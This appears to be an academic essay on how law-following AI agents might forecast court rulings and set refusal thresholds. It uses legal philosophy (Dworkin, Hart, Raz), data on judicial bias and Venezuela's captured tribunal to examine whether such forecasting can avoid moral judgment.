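Besides acting or refusing, an agent can seek legal advice or choose a safer alternative. Suppose a company's agent is considering buying a database of customer records and estimates a 30% chance that the purchase is illegal. A needless refusal would cost $10,000 and an unlawful purchase $90,000. A lawyer could settle the question for $2,000. The agent could also buy a smaller database that includes only people who had agreed to the sale, which would be worth $1,000 less to the company and carry a 1% risk of illegality.

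| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the full database | 0.30 × $90,000 | $27,000 |
| Refuse | 0.70 × $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Consult the lawyer first | Fee only | $2,000 |
| Buy the smaller database | (0.01 × $90,000) + $1,000 | $1,900 |

The smaller database is the best choice by a small margin. Without it, consulting the lawyer would be worthwhile for any forecast between about 2% and 80%. Below that range the agent should buy the full database, and above it the agent should refuse.

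The calculation overstates the value of consulting a lawyer, because in a hard case the lawyer may only confirm that the chance is about 30%. The company would then have spent $2,000 and would still face the $7,000 expected cost of refusing. Legal advice is most useful when the agent has missed something a specialist would know. Paying for advice about a single kettle makes no sense, because the fee would exceed the cost of a needless refusal. But a developer could pay for one opinion on shopping agents and use it for millions of orders.

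Asking the principal is easier and helps when the doubt is about facts. In the earlier example of a person who might not own the account she wanted to use, the overall chance of illegality was 27%. Proof of ownership would reduce it to 10%, low enough for an agent with a 20% threshold to go ahead. But the principal's approval does not make an unlawful act lawful, and she may want the law broken. Even then, asking her can make it harder for her to claim later that she did not know.

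An agent can often avoid the dispute by choosing a safer method. The shopper's agent could buy the kettle from a store that allows agents, or find the right product on Amazon's public pages and leave the shopper to log in and order it. The agent should forecast the legality of the alternative separately, because a small change in method may not change how a court would rule.

### Where the costs come from

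A court can tell the agent whether an act was unlawful, but not the value of V or R. Damages are not a reliable measure of V, because they usually compensate the person who sued and leave out harm to everyone else. In the prison example they would be zero. The law has no standard figure even for deaths, and Lemley and Casey cite estimates of the value of a life from around the world that range from $70,000 to $16.3 million. R is even harder to find in court records, because a shopper whose agent wrongly refuses to buy a kettle will almost never sue.

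American civil courts usually decide disputed facts by what is more likely than not, a threshold of 50%, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Both standards set how sure a court must be about the facts before it rules against someone. If a developer borrowed the criminal standard, the agent would go ahead unless its action was almost certainly illegal.

A legislature or regulator could set a refusal threshold for AI agents, as tax authorities have set standards for how well supported a taxpayer's position must be. Without such a rule, the developer has to choose the threshold, which may or may not be a moral choice. Two developers could accept the same 30% forecast for the kettle but set thresholds of 10% and 50%, so that one agent would buy it and the other would refuse. A later court ruling on the purchase would show whether it was lawful, but not which developer had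 chosen the right threshold.

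## Whether forecasting avoids moral judgment

The refusal threshold is one of several places where moral judgment could enter a system whose developer hoped to avoid it. Judges apply moral standards, so forecasting their decisions involves predicting their moral views. The developer also makes design choices, such as which court the forecaster should predict, and someone has to decide that the agent should follow the forecasts. A forecast's content could be morally neutral even if the forecaster's design or the decision to defer to courts is not.

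### Predicting a moral view without sharing it

Some legal rules use openly moral terms. American courts may refuse to enforce a contract term they find unconscionable, which roughly means that one side had no meaningful choice and the term unreasonably favours the other. A person who accidentally injures someone is liable if he failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury has to decide how much care is reasonable.

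Suppose a furniture shop that sells on credit has an AI agent draft its contracts. The owner wants a clause letting the shop take back everything a customer has bought there if she misses one payment. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a clause with much the same effect. It held that courts could refuse to enforce unconscionable terms and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether this clause was unconscionable.

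To forecast a ruling on the owner's clause, the agent needs to know how much judges care that a poor customer has few other places to shop, and how much they care about the shop's risk in lending to people who may not repay. It doesn't need its own view about which matters more. Davis (2018) makes the same distinction in *Law Without Mind*, an article on AI and the philosophy of law. He argues that a machine can describe or predict what people believe about morality, which is a social fact, but that deciding what is actually right takes what he calls a substantive moral judgment.

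The legal positivist Joseph Raz described another way to talk about duties without endorsing them. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagined telling a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. A speaker who eats meat means that, from a vegetarian's point of view, the friend should not eat it. He is not giving his own moral view, nor is he reporting the friend's beliefs, since the friend may not know what is in the dish. Raz called this a detached statement and thought that lawyers and law teachers make them all the time. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), his example was a Catholic expert on Jewish law who advises an Orthodox Jewish friend.

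A detached statement about the law is not a forecast, as the furniture shop's clause shows.

| Statement about the clause | What the speaker claims | What would show that the speaker is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committed: "This clause is unfair" | The clause really is unfair | A better moral argument |
| Detached: "In law, this clause is unconscionable" | This follows from the standards that courts accept | An error in applying those standards |
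| Forecast: "A court would strike this clause down" | Judges would rule this way | A court enforces the clause |

An agent can keep its own morality out of its answers equally well by making only detached statements or only forecasts. Forecasting has an advantage in hard cases. If judges agree that unconscionable terms are bad but disagree about what makes a term unconscionable, their shared standards may not lead to a conclusion the agent could state, but it can still estimate how likely they are to strike a term down.

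### Dworkin's challenge

In "Hard Cases" (1975), Ronald Dworkin argued that finding the law can take moral judgment. He rejected Hart's view that judges have discretion when no rule settles a case, because he thought principles, which protect people's rights, still bind them. He thought judges should mostly leave policies, which pursue collective goals such as lower prices, to legislatures. On this view, one side usually has a right to win before anyone has ruled, and the judge's job is to find out which.

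Dworkin gave the example of a chess tournament in which a player forfeits the game if he "unreasonably" annoys his opponent. One player unnerves another by smiling at him continually. The rules do not define "unreasonably", but the referee cannot decide however he likes. He has to ask what kind of game chess is, for instance whether it tests only the intellect or also the nerves, and choose the answer that makes the best sense of its rules and customs.

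Dworkin imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman skill and patience. Hercules works out the principles that best justify the constitution, statutes and precedents as a whole. He can dismiss some past rulings as mistakes, but only if he has a principled account of which ones and why. Ordinary judges do a small part of the same work.

*Law's Empire* (1986) divides legal interpretation into two tests. As Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a reading of the law must first fit past decisions well enough to be eligible. The judge then chooses the eligible reading that puts the legal record in the best moral light. She considers both abstract justice and what her community thinks is fair, and when these conflict, she must decide which should prevail.

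Dworkin's main example was an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A mother heard at home that her family had been in a car accident. At the hospital, about two hours after the crash, she learned that her daughter was dead and saw her husband and other children badly hurt. She sued the careless driver for her shock. In earlier cases, people had won compensation for shock if they saw the accident or came upon it soon afterwards.

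Dworkin's judge first considers the principle that people have a right to compensation for shock they suffer at the scene but not for shock they suffer later. It matches the precedents, but the judge rejects it because it gives no moral reason for the distinction. Two stronger principles remain. Under one, careless people must pay for any injury they could reasonably have foreseen. The other makes an exception when the total cost would be ruinous and far out of proportion to their fault. If both fit the precedents, the judge has to decide which is better. Caputo points out that fitting a machine learning model to data is different, because it includes no check on whether the resulting pattern states a principle of justice.

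If Dworkin is right, a lawyer who says that the law entitled the mother to compensation is making a claim about the best justification of past decisions. The lawyer could be right even if a forecaster correctly said that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, would probably rule against her, because the forecast is about how five judges would vote. The Lords ruled for her in 1982, but on Dworkin's view that ruling could have been a mistake.

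Dworkin's challenge also weakens the case for forecasting only in hard cases, a restriction meant to limit the damage from mistaken rulings. He thought that courts can get the law wrong in hard cases too, so an agent that follows an accurate forecast in one could still be breaking the law.

### The positivist reply

Hart answered that when the law leaves a question open, the judge has no existing answer to get wrong. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) illustrates this with Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a tricycle, or a military truck that the town wants to put up as a memorial. A judge has to choose in light of the rule's purpose, and her decision helps settle the rule's meaning for later cases.

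This reply answers the charge that the agent has misread existing law. But if the judge is making new law, the agent is following law that it expects the judge to make. As Sachs said of the *Erie* guess, nobody counts an expected statute as current law. A positivist developer could still have good reasons to follow the forecast, such as wanting the agent to act consistently with later rulings, but obedience to existing law would not be one of them.

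Raz thought a statute can tell judges to apply a moral standard without making morality part of the law. Similarly, an English court may have to apply French law to a contract made in Paris, but this doesn't make French law part of English law. On this view, a judge who decides that a clause is unconscionable is using moral reasoning to carry out a legal instruction.

Other positivists disagree with Raz. Davis distinguishes exclusive positivists, who hold that morality is never part of what the law is, from inclusive positivists, who think it can be if social facts make it so, such as a legislature adopting a moral test. An inclusive positivist could therefore say that the law on the furniture clause depends on whether the clause really is unconscionable. For that clause, Dworkin and an inclusive positivist could agree that the forecaster and the judge are answering different questions.

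Raz also argued, in "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985), that law could not serve its purpose if people had to settle moral questions to find out what it requires. Suppose two people ask an arbitrator to divide some money fairly. Her award is useless to them if they have to work out the fair division themselves to learn what she decided. The developer relies on law for a similar reason, to let an agent act without first settling whose ethics are right. The argument is weaker in a hard case, because the court has not yet ruled and the agent is guessing what it will decide.

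### Whether an agent needs the judge's answer

The furniture shop's agent has to decide whether to write the clause. It doesn't have to justify a judgment to the losing side, and it can act on a forecast without knowing which principle best justifies the precedents, just as people act on a doctor's diagnosis that they couldn't have reached themselves.

A forecast may also be evidence of the right answer. If judges are trying to find the best justification and are better at it than chance, a strong forecast that they would strike the clause down is some reason to think the law forbids it, even on Dworkin's view. This inference fails when judges tend to make the same mistake. Davis lists common misunderstandings, cognitive biases and unconscious prejudice among the reasons the most popular reading of the law may be predictably wrong.

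Davis thinks the need for moral judgment depends on why someone is interpreting the law, a position he calls Legal Dualism. An investor who wants to know what a lawsuit might cost can list the possible rulings and their probabilities, and for that purpose legal positivism describes the law best. A judge looks to the law for guidance about what she should do, so she has to pick one reading. When legal sources don't settle the matter, she needs moral judgment to choose.

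A law-following AI seems closer to the judge, because its purpose is to obey the law and not just to estimate the cost of a lawsuit. Davis makes a similar argument about lawyers who advise the makers of self-driving cars. A lawyer in court can press a doubtful argument because a judge will examine it. But a carmaker's decisions may kill people before any judge sees them, so Davis thinks its lawyers have a particularly strong duty to judge for themselves what the law requires. An AI agent also acts before any court has examined its reasoning.

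Davis's example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank made it unusually dangerous in rear-end collisions. Ford argued that it did not owe punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, because the law required malice and Ford had not wanted to hurt anyone. In 1981 a California appeals court disagreed, holding that malice included treating compensation as a business cost instead of fixing the defect. Davis acknowledges that one ruling cannot prove that people have a moral duty to obey the law. The ruling also counts more against a company that treats legal penalties as a price for breaking the law than against an agent with a fixed refusal threshold.

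In an essay on civil disobedience, Dworkin discussed the Jehovah's Witnesses whose children refused to salute the flag when the Supreme Court still let schools require it. He thought that an ordinary citizen who has considered the courts' views may still follow his own reasonable judgment of what the law requires, and that people who do so help courts test and improve the law.

It doesn't follow that an AI agent should have the same freedom. A believer who refuses to salute risks his own punishment and gives a court one case to consider, but if a widely used agent misread the constitution, other people would bear many of the consequences. O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about unorthodox legal conclusions is therefore a reason to make the agent defer, even if Dworkin is right about citizens. But this argument concerns the proper role of machines and doesn't show that an agent can learn what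 the law is from a forecast.

Davis also assumed that AI could not make substantive moral judgments, which was easier to accept in 2018 than it is now. Caputo notes that language models seem able to give safer and more helpful answers by following even a principle as vague as doing what is "good for humanity." People dispute whether the models are judging or only imitating human judgments. If machines can judge for themselves, the case for forecasting has to rest on the claim that they should not.

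### Predicting a judge who reasons morally

In principle, a forecaster could predict moral rulings without moral reasoning. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a Martian who knows the position of all the matter in the universe and uses this to predict the document a human judge would have written. Afrouzi argues that judgments made by prediction lack a normative rationale (reasons that justify the ruling), and that human judges should therefore not delegate their work to AI. But for an agent that only has to act, the example supports relying on prediction, because the Martian's forecast would be perfect and would use no moral premises.

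Nobody can build the Martian, so a real agent has to use past rulings. If courts have often struck down clauses like the furniture shop's, the agent can rely on the resemblance. But in a new kind of case, it has to know which resemblances judges will care about. Suppose the shop wants to disable a customer's smart refrigerator remotely when she misses a payment. That resembles repossession, because she loses the use of it, but it also resembles a threat, because her food will spoil. To predict which comparison a judge will find stronger, the agent has to work through the argument much as the judge would.

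An agent predicting a judge's decision can reason from the judge's moral premises without adopting them, much as Raz's Catholic expert reasons about Jewish law. It needs skill in moral reasoning but doesn't have to endorse the conclusion. A developer who uses such an agent still has a machine that reasons morally, and has to check whose premises it is using.

Checking is difficult because a judge's premises are hard to observe. Caputo writes that outsiders apparently cannot know what a judge following Dworkin's method will decide, because they do not know exactly what she means by justice and fairness. Dworkin admitted that each judge relies on a fairly individual conception of the law, and that weighing its parts may be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". If a judge has left little record of her views, a language model may fill the gaps with moral assumptions from its training.

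A developer can test whether a model is relying on its own premises by asking it to forecast the same new case for judges with known and opposing views. If the forecasts barely differ where the judges would likely disagree, the model is probably using its own premises. One reason to run this test is that prompting GPT-4o to decide more like a human judge made little difference in the simulated war crimes appeal.

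Some cases are easier because judges can agree on a result without sharing values. Caputo describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept the same decision for different and perhaps incompatible reasons. One judge may strike down the furniture clause because it exploits the poor, and another because the customer never understood it. The agent can forecast their votes without deciding which reason is better. But if the shop starts explaining the clause clearly to every customer, the agent will need to know the reasons, because only the second judge might then change her vote.

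A judge may also be unsure of her own values. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, examines this problem, which she calls normative uncertainty and defines as uncertainty about what one ought to do. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that customers should have to keep bargains like the furniture contract, and a 40% chance that the law should protect them. She thinks that wrongly enforcing the clause would be a serious wrong, which she scores at 10, and that wrongly striking it down would be a minor one, which she scores at 2. Her expected moral costs are

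enforce: 0.4 × 10 = 4

strike down: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The judge strikes the clause down even though she thinks enforcing it is probably fair. A program that predicted her vote from the moral view she finds more likely would be wrong. The calculation assumes that she can measure two moral views on one scale, which many philosophers doubt, and few judges would do the arithmetic. But a judge could reach the same result by asking which mistake she would regret more.

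Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to this kind of uncertainty will not give the kind of explanation that people demand from machines. In the example, a judge writing honestly would have to admit that the clause is probably fair, and she might prefer to write that it is unfair. A model that learned from her opinion would then overestimate her commitment to protecting customers, and its prediction for her next case might be overconfident because the stakes could be different.

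### The developer's choices

Some of the developer's choices need only legal knowledge. One way to identify them is to imagine two developers who agree on all the facts and on what the law is. If they could still reasonably disagree about a choice, the law has not settled it.

For an ordinary contract dispute, the law usually identifies which courts could hear the case and which one would decide a final appeal, so two developers would have little to argue about. But they could disagree about whether an agent should follow one regional appeals court or a panel of judges from around the country. That choice is political because it determines which judges have power over the agent's behaviour.

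Labelling past cases for training is also mostly a legal task. A lawyer can tell whether a court ruled that a clause was valid or that the customer sued too late, and knows that a reversed judgment no longer counts. Deciding whether to remove the effect of improper motives is harder. Davis considers a machine that predicts only the moral judgments behind rulings and leaves out judges' self-interest, mental shortcuts and biases. He objects that rulings mix all of these together, and that the machine could not separate the moral judgments from the rest without making moral judgments itself. A developer who leaves everything in avoids this problem, but the forecast will reproduce any bias the judges have.

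Caputo is more hopeful that a machine could be impartial. He suggests training a model on past cases and using it to check whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of them, which would give "a relatively objective measure" of whether she is following her own preferences. But he also relies on Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so someone needs a theory of which similarities matter. Even if the model has no political goals, the people who choose its cases and features can influence its answer.

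This objection is less serious for a forecaster than for a model that checks judges. If two developers disagree about whether a customer's income matters, they can compare versions with and without it to see which predicts new rulings better. They cannot use this test to settle whether a judge should have considered her income.

Setting the refusal threshold is the clearest moral choice, since it depends on how much harm to a customer would justify refusing the shop owner's instruction, which no forecast can establish. Even a rule that seems to treat everyone equally can be disputed. In an example from Davis, a self-driving car must choose between a drunk driver who has caused an emergency and a child crossing the street. One manoeuvre gives the driver a 5% chance of survival and the child 55%, for an expected 0.6 survivors. The other gives the driver 95% and the child 5%, for an expected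 1.0. A car that maximises the expected number of survivors would choose the second manoeuvre, favouring the drunk driver over the child, and many people would think that wrong.

If a legislature set the threshold, a developer who followed it would only be complying with the law. The legislators would still have made a moral choice, but they have more authority to make it than a company does.

### The decision to defer

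Even a perfect forecast of court decisions does not establish that an agent should follow it. Davis argues that choosing the most likely reading of the law is a moral judgment, because the most likely reading may not be the right one. This holds whether or not machines can reason morally. A developer who makes the agent defer to courts needs a reason, and respect for democratic institutions, a wish to treat similar people alike, and doubt about the company's right to impose its own values are all moral or political reasons.

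Legal philosophers call a similar position normative positivism. As Davis describes them, normative positivists start from a moral judgment that leads them to conclude that people interpreting the law should make no others. He suggests that Justice Antonin Scalia may have been one, since Scalia could be read as holding that unelected judges in a democracy should keep their own morality out of the law. Davis adds that programmers could make the initial judgment and leave the machine to interpret the law without morality. The predictive approach fits this description, since the agent can work without moral commitments of its own only because its developer has already made one.

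Building that commitment into the machine has a drawback if the developer is unsure about it. Cox warns that giving a machine fixed objectives can stop it from rationally considering normative uncertainty, which makes it harder to aim at a better decision. Frazier and Cox (2026), discussing her article on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, raise the related problem that people who defend machine decisions as "better" assume they already know what better means. An agent with a fixed instruction to follow the forecast would do so even when its developer would have had second thoughts. The developer could tell it to stop and ask a person when a forecast points to something that seems seriously wrong, but someone would then have to decide what counts as seriously wrong.

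People may still find it easier to agree on deferring to courts than on a full set of values. A religious conservative and a secular liberal could both want AI agents to follow the courts, the conservative because he values order and the liberal because she distrusts technology companies. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, but about a procedure instead of a single case. Someone who thinks the courts are unjust would probably not join it.

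## What happens when courts are biased or captured

A person may distrust the courts because rulings depend on which judge hears the case, because judges treat some groups worse than others, or because the government controls the judges. The more accurately an AI predicts court decisions, the more closely its predictions reproduce these faults. An AI that acts on those predictions repeats the faults in decisions that no judge will ever review.

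### The luck of the draw

The outcome of a US asylum case can depend heavily on which judge hears it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 400,000 asylum decisions. In Miami's immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Half of the court's judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average. Grant rates also varied among the government officers who decide many applications before any judge sees them. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%.

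Stronger cases probably don't explain why some judges have high grant rates. Clerks often assign asylum cases at random, and each of these comparisons covers people from a single country, so judges with large caseloads should have seen a similar mix of strong and weak cases. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, which have nothing to do with whether an applicant faces persecution.

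The figures are about twenty years old, but later researchers have built on them. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues trained a program to predict how asylum cases would end. A lawyer who needed forecasts would welcome its success, but the researchers presented it as a further reason to worry about justice, because a result that is predictable early on may not depend on what the applicant later proves.

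An agent that does not know which judge will hear a case has to average over the possible judges. If half the Colombians went to the harsh Miami judge and half to the generous one, the forecast would be 46.5%, which matches neither judge's record. Once the agent learns the judge's name, its forecast becomes much more accurate but also much more arbitrary, since two people with the same claim would get opposite forecasts depending on their judge.

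Courts struggle to reduce this variation because telling judges how many cases to grant would interfere with their independence. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas and recommend better training and stronger appellate review. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar whom the *Stanford Law Review* asked to respond, also cautioned against drastic measures. An AI developer has an easier task, since an agent can average the judges' views without instructing any of them.

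The average of all the judges may itself lean politically. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recount a dispute between Harry Edwards, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, and the law professor Richard Revesz. Edwards had written that law, not personal politics, controls what judges decide. Revesz studied the Washington court's rulings on environmental regulations and found that Republican judges voted more often than Democratic ones to strike down rules that industry had challenged on procedural grounds, while Democratic judges did so more often when environmental groups had brought the challenge. Edwards rejected the findings. If Revesz was right, the average depends partly on which party has recently appointed more judges.

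### Bias that most judges share

Averaging judges' decisions does not remove a bias that most of them share. The best-known US evidence concerns criminal sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in federal courts from fiscal year 2017 through 2021. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than White men, and Hispanic men received sentences 11.2% longer than White men. Women received sentences 29.2% shorter than men.

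The Commission used regression, a statistical method, to compare people who were alike in every respect it had recorded, including the type of offence, the sentence recommended by the federal guidelines, any mandatory minimum, guilty pleas, weapons, and past violence. Most of the remaining difference arose when judges chose between prison and probation, which lets an offender stay out of prison under supervision. Black men were 23.4% less likely than White men to receive only probation. Among people who went to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7% longer than White men's, but for terms above five years they were about 1% shorter.

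The Commission does not claim to have found the cause. It lacked data on decisions by police and prosecutors, including the charges they brought and the plea bargains they offered, and it advises caution with any such analysis. Its previous report put the gap between Black and White men at 19.1%, but the Commission has since changed its statistical model, so the drop to 13.4% does not show that courts became fairer.

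Some of the disparity may come from the sentencing rules themselves. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) found that Black defendants received sentences about 19 months longer than White defendants on average. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. After allowing for these factors, the researchers still found significant differences in 14 court districts, which they saw as evidence of possible unequal treatment by judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers. So a forecaster that removed judges' prejudice from its predictions could still reproduce much of the gap, because the rules fall more heavily on one group.

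A law-following agent mostly needs to predict whether an act is lawful, not how long a sentence will be. But a similar bias in rulings on legality would create a larger disparity in the agent's behavior than in the rulings themselves. For example, a police department's agent might have to decide whether to help with car searches. Suppose that for one kind of search, courts rule against the police in 20% of cases when the driver is Black and 30% when the driver is White, with the facts otherwise the same. An accurate agent with a refusal threshold of 25% would then help to search every Black driver and refuse to help search any White driver.

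In this example, no forecast can be both well calibrated for each group and equal for both. If the agent gives every driver the same 25%, it will be five points too high for Black drivers and five points too low for White ones. The loss of accuracy is tiny, however. With equal numbers of drivers in each group, the Brier score rises by only

0.05² = 0.0025

from 0.185 to 0.1875. A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss the difference between a forecaster that discriminates and one that does not.

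Deleting race from the case files might not help, because a model can often infer it from a neighbourhood or a name. A developer should therefore alter only the driver's race in a file and see whether the forecast changes. A second test should compare the average forecasts for Black and White drivers in searches that lawyers consider legally alike. A model could pass the first test and fail the second if it had learned to treat certain neighbourhoods differently.

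### A court that never rules against the government on what matters

A captured court rules according to the wishes of a government, party or private interest. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice is a much-studied example. In December 2004, a legislature controlled by supporters of President Hugo Chávez expanded the tribunal from 20 to 32 judges and named 17 new ones, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela’s Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024), which calls the expansion illegal. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) call Chávez's wider overhaul of the judiciary an assault disguised as modernization. They estimate its effect on judicial independence by comparing Venezuela with countries that made no radical constitutional changes.

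People often repeat that the tribunal never ruled against the government. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) gave this as the main finding of four Venezuelan lawyers who had examined 45,474 decisions over nine years. But the same article mentions two occasions on which the tribunal did overrule the government, and the lawyers' own group later published more detailed figures. Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), a report to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, includes these counts for 2005 to 2013:

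| Type of case | Decided | Won in full or in part by whoever brought it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to administrative decisions | 1,197 | 118 (10%) |
| Claims for money from public bodies | 363 | 89 (25%) |
| Private parties' requests for urgent orders against public bodies | 966 | 17 (2%) |
| Public bodies' requests for urgent orders against private parties | 100 | 99 (99%) |
| Challenges over elections to public office | 50 | 12 (24%) |

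The government's side did lose cases. The tribunal also struck down parts of several national statutes and two presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the office that represents the state in court. But it never upheld a claim that the president had violated someone's constitutional rights, and it never annulled a statute that expanded the government's powers. Nine of the successful election challenges were between the government's allies and the opposition, and the allies won eight. The figures support the claim that the government never lost a case that was politically important to it, but the group that compiled them was campaigning against the tribunal and decided which cases counted as important.

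Losing rates alone do not prove capture, since people may bring weak cases against any government. The urgent orders are more suspicious, though public bodies may have made stronger requests. The tribunal's later conduct is stronger evidence of capture. After the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015, the tribunal nullified the legislature's powers in a series of rulings. The Organization of American States called decisions by the tribunal "an alteration of the constitutional order" (quoted in International Commission of Jurists, 2017). The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights described two of them as a usurpation of legislative functions.

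Landau and Dixon (2020), in *Abusive Judicial Review*, use the Venezuelan rulings as a main example of judges intentionally attacking the core of electoral democracy. In what they call the weak form, a court upholds an authoritarian government's actions. In the strong form, the court itself undermines democracy, for instance by banning an opposition party or abolishing a president's term limit. They argue that rulers use courts for this because people associate judicial review with democracy and the rule of law, which makes the attack harder to recognize and oppose. Tushnet (2021), reviewing related work by the same scholars, found some of their arguments mistaken or overstated, though productive.

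Suppose that in 2016 a Venezuelan minister had told a law-following AI agent to stop all payments to the elected legislature. The agent would have correctly predicted from the Supreme Tribunal's record that the court would almost certainly uphold the order, and would then have stopped the payments. Such a court is easy to predict because the government wins every important case. A developer therefore can't use high predictive accuracy to judge whether a court deserves to be followed.

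This is the kind of order that law-following AI is supposed to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI should obey the law partly because an independent judiciary interprets it. That reason fails if the judiciary is no longer independent. The Lawfare proceedings include independent veto points among the legal tools that stop unlawful government action before it happens. Capturing the tribunal removes one veto point. Replacing a human official, who might have refused to stop the payments, with an agent that follows the tribunal's expected rulings removes another.

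### One judge and every agent

Courts have always made mistakes, but their rulings take effect through many people. Lawyers read a ruling differently, officials apply it at different speeds, and some of the people affected appeal. A ruling that updates the forecasts of every law-following AI agent could change the conduct of millions of them within hours, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a single trial judge's eccentricities. They also expect judges to face more pressure to use that power as agents take on more important work.

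Litigants would make this worse if they could choose where to sue. A company that wanted agents to stop buying from its competitors would need only one sympathetic judge. A government that wanted agents to follow its orders would gain more from capturing a high court than it does now, when it still has to persuade officials to carry out the court's rulings.

O'Keefe and colleagues' suggested remedy, a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country, has a precedent. Congress sends certain election cases first to three judges instead of one, because such cases need an unusual degree of public acceptance. If a share *q* of all judges holds some view and three judges vote independently, the chance that at least two of them hold it is

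3q² − 2q³

| Share of judges who hold the view | Chance that one random judge adopts it | Chance that a random panel of three adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% |

The panel protects very well against eccentric judges. But once more than half of the judges share a bias, a panel is more likely than a single judge to rule in line with it. If the government has filled the judiciary with loyalists, random selection would mostly pick loyalists. Real judges also talk to each other and may follow the most senior member, so the panel would protect against eccentrics somewhat less than the table suggests.

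### Averaging, discounting and imagining a better court

A developer could pool courts without waiting for Congress to create panels, by having the agent forecast what most judges of a given rank would hold. The law identifies the judges and gives those of the same rank equal authority, so the developer can count each one once without assessing their quality. The developer still has to make the political choice of whether to pool judges from one region or the whole country. Pooling also departs from existing law if the local appeals court has a binding precedent that most judges elsewhere would reject.

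Discounting requires more from the developer. For the biased car searches, American law provides part of the standard. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so a developer can insist on one forecast for both groups. But the ban does not settle whether that forecast should be 20%, 30% or something in between. The agent helps with all the searches at 20% and refuses them all at 30%. Both policies treat drivers equally, so the choice depends on how much the developer values privacy and effective policing.

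A developer who removes a lawful influence, such as the advantage of an expensive lawyer, is applying a view of fairness that the legal system has not adopted. The same is true of removing disparities that come from the sentencing rules, since a legislature or commission chose those rules and judges must apply them.

For a court under political control, the developer could reduce the weight of its rulings and give more to another estimate of the law. Take the order to stop paying the legislature. If the forecast for the tribunal puts the chance of illegality at 2%, and independent constitutional lawyers put it at 90%, an agent that gives the tribunal a weight of 0.3 would calculate

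(0.3 × 0.02) + (0.7 × 0.90) = 0.636

The agent would refuse to stop the payments at any threshold below about 64%. If it gave the tribunal a weight of 0.9, the result would fall to about 11%, and an agent with a threshold of 20% would stop the payments. The decision therefore depends on the weight, which nobody can derive from the tribunal's rulings.

A developer could call a court captured on legal grounds. Un Estado de Derecho argues that the 2004 appointments to Venezuela's tribunal were unconstitutional. But the tribunal has the final say on the country's constitution, so a developer who accepts the argument has already rejected its authority. The developer could instead rely on an outside body such as the Inter-American Commission. The company then wouldn't make the decision itself, but the process may be slow. The condemnations of the 2017 rulings came more than twelve years after the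 tribunal's expansion, although the UN's Committee against Torture had voiced concern about judicial independence by 2014.

Landau and Dixon want international bodies to view some high court decisions more sceptically, as legal realists do. Their definition of an abusive ruling would be hard for an AI agent to apply, because the agent would have to decide what belongs to the core of electoral democracy and whether the judges meant to attack it. The first question depends on political theory, and judges who are dismantling a democracy will not admit it in their opinions.

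The most ambitious remedy is to predict the decisions of an idealized court, one with the same constitution and statutes but with judges whom nobody can threaten, bribe or dismiss. In a more modest version, the developer could train the agent only on rulings from before the capture and have it predict how those judges would have decided the new case. This standard rests largely on history and law, but it becomes less useful with every new statute and every dispute unlike the old ones. It also assumes that the earlier judges were independent.

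In a bolder version, the developer also removes racial bias, political loyalty, carelessness and bad reasoning from the judges whose decisions the agent predicts. Removing each fault requires a standard of good judging, and only some of these standards come from law. If the developer removes every fault, the agent is again predicting what a perfect judge would decide.

Either version gives up the main practical advantage of forecasting, which is that people can check a forecast against a later ruling. An idealized court never rules, so nobody can show that a forecast of it was wrong. Two developers with different politics could train agents to forecast an "independent" supreme court, get opposite answers, and each claim that the other's court is biased.

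### Why an agent might defer anyway

The argument for following courts allows for some errors, because a lawsuit would settle nothing if everyone could disregard a final judgment they thought was wrong. The losing side has to pay or obey even when the judges misread the statute, and most people accept this because otherwise the stronger party would prevail. An AI agent has, if anything, less claim than a citizen to disregard a judgment, since it answers to no voters and every copy of it may make the same mistake at once.

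Accusations of capture are also common in countries whose courts are working normally. People could see the US Supreme Court's decision to overrule its 1935 precedent on firing federal commissioners as the correction of an old error or as a favour to the president. Party differences of the kind that Revesz found do not amount to capture, because a judge may hold a legal philosophy sincerely and vote against the president who appointed her. A developer who diagnosed capture too quickly would give a private company's agents a veto over a legitimate court.

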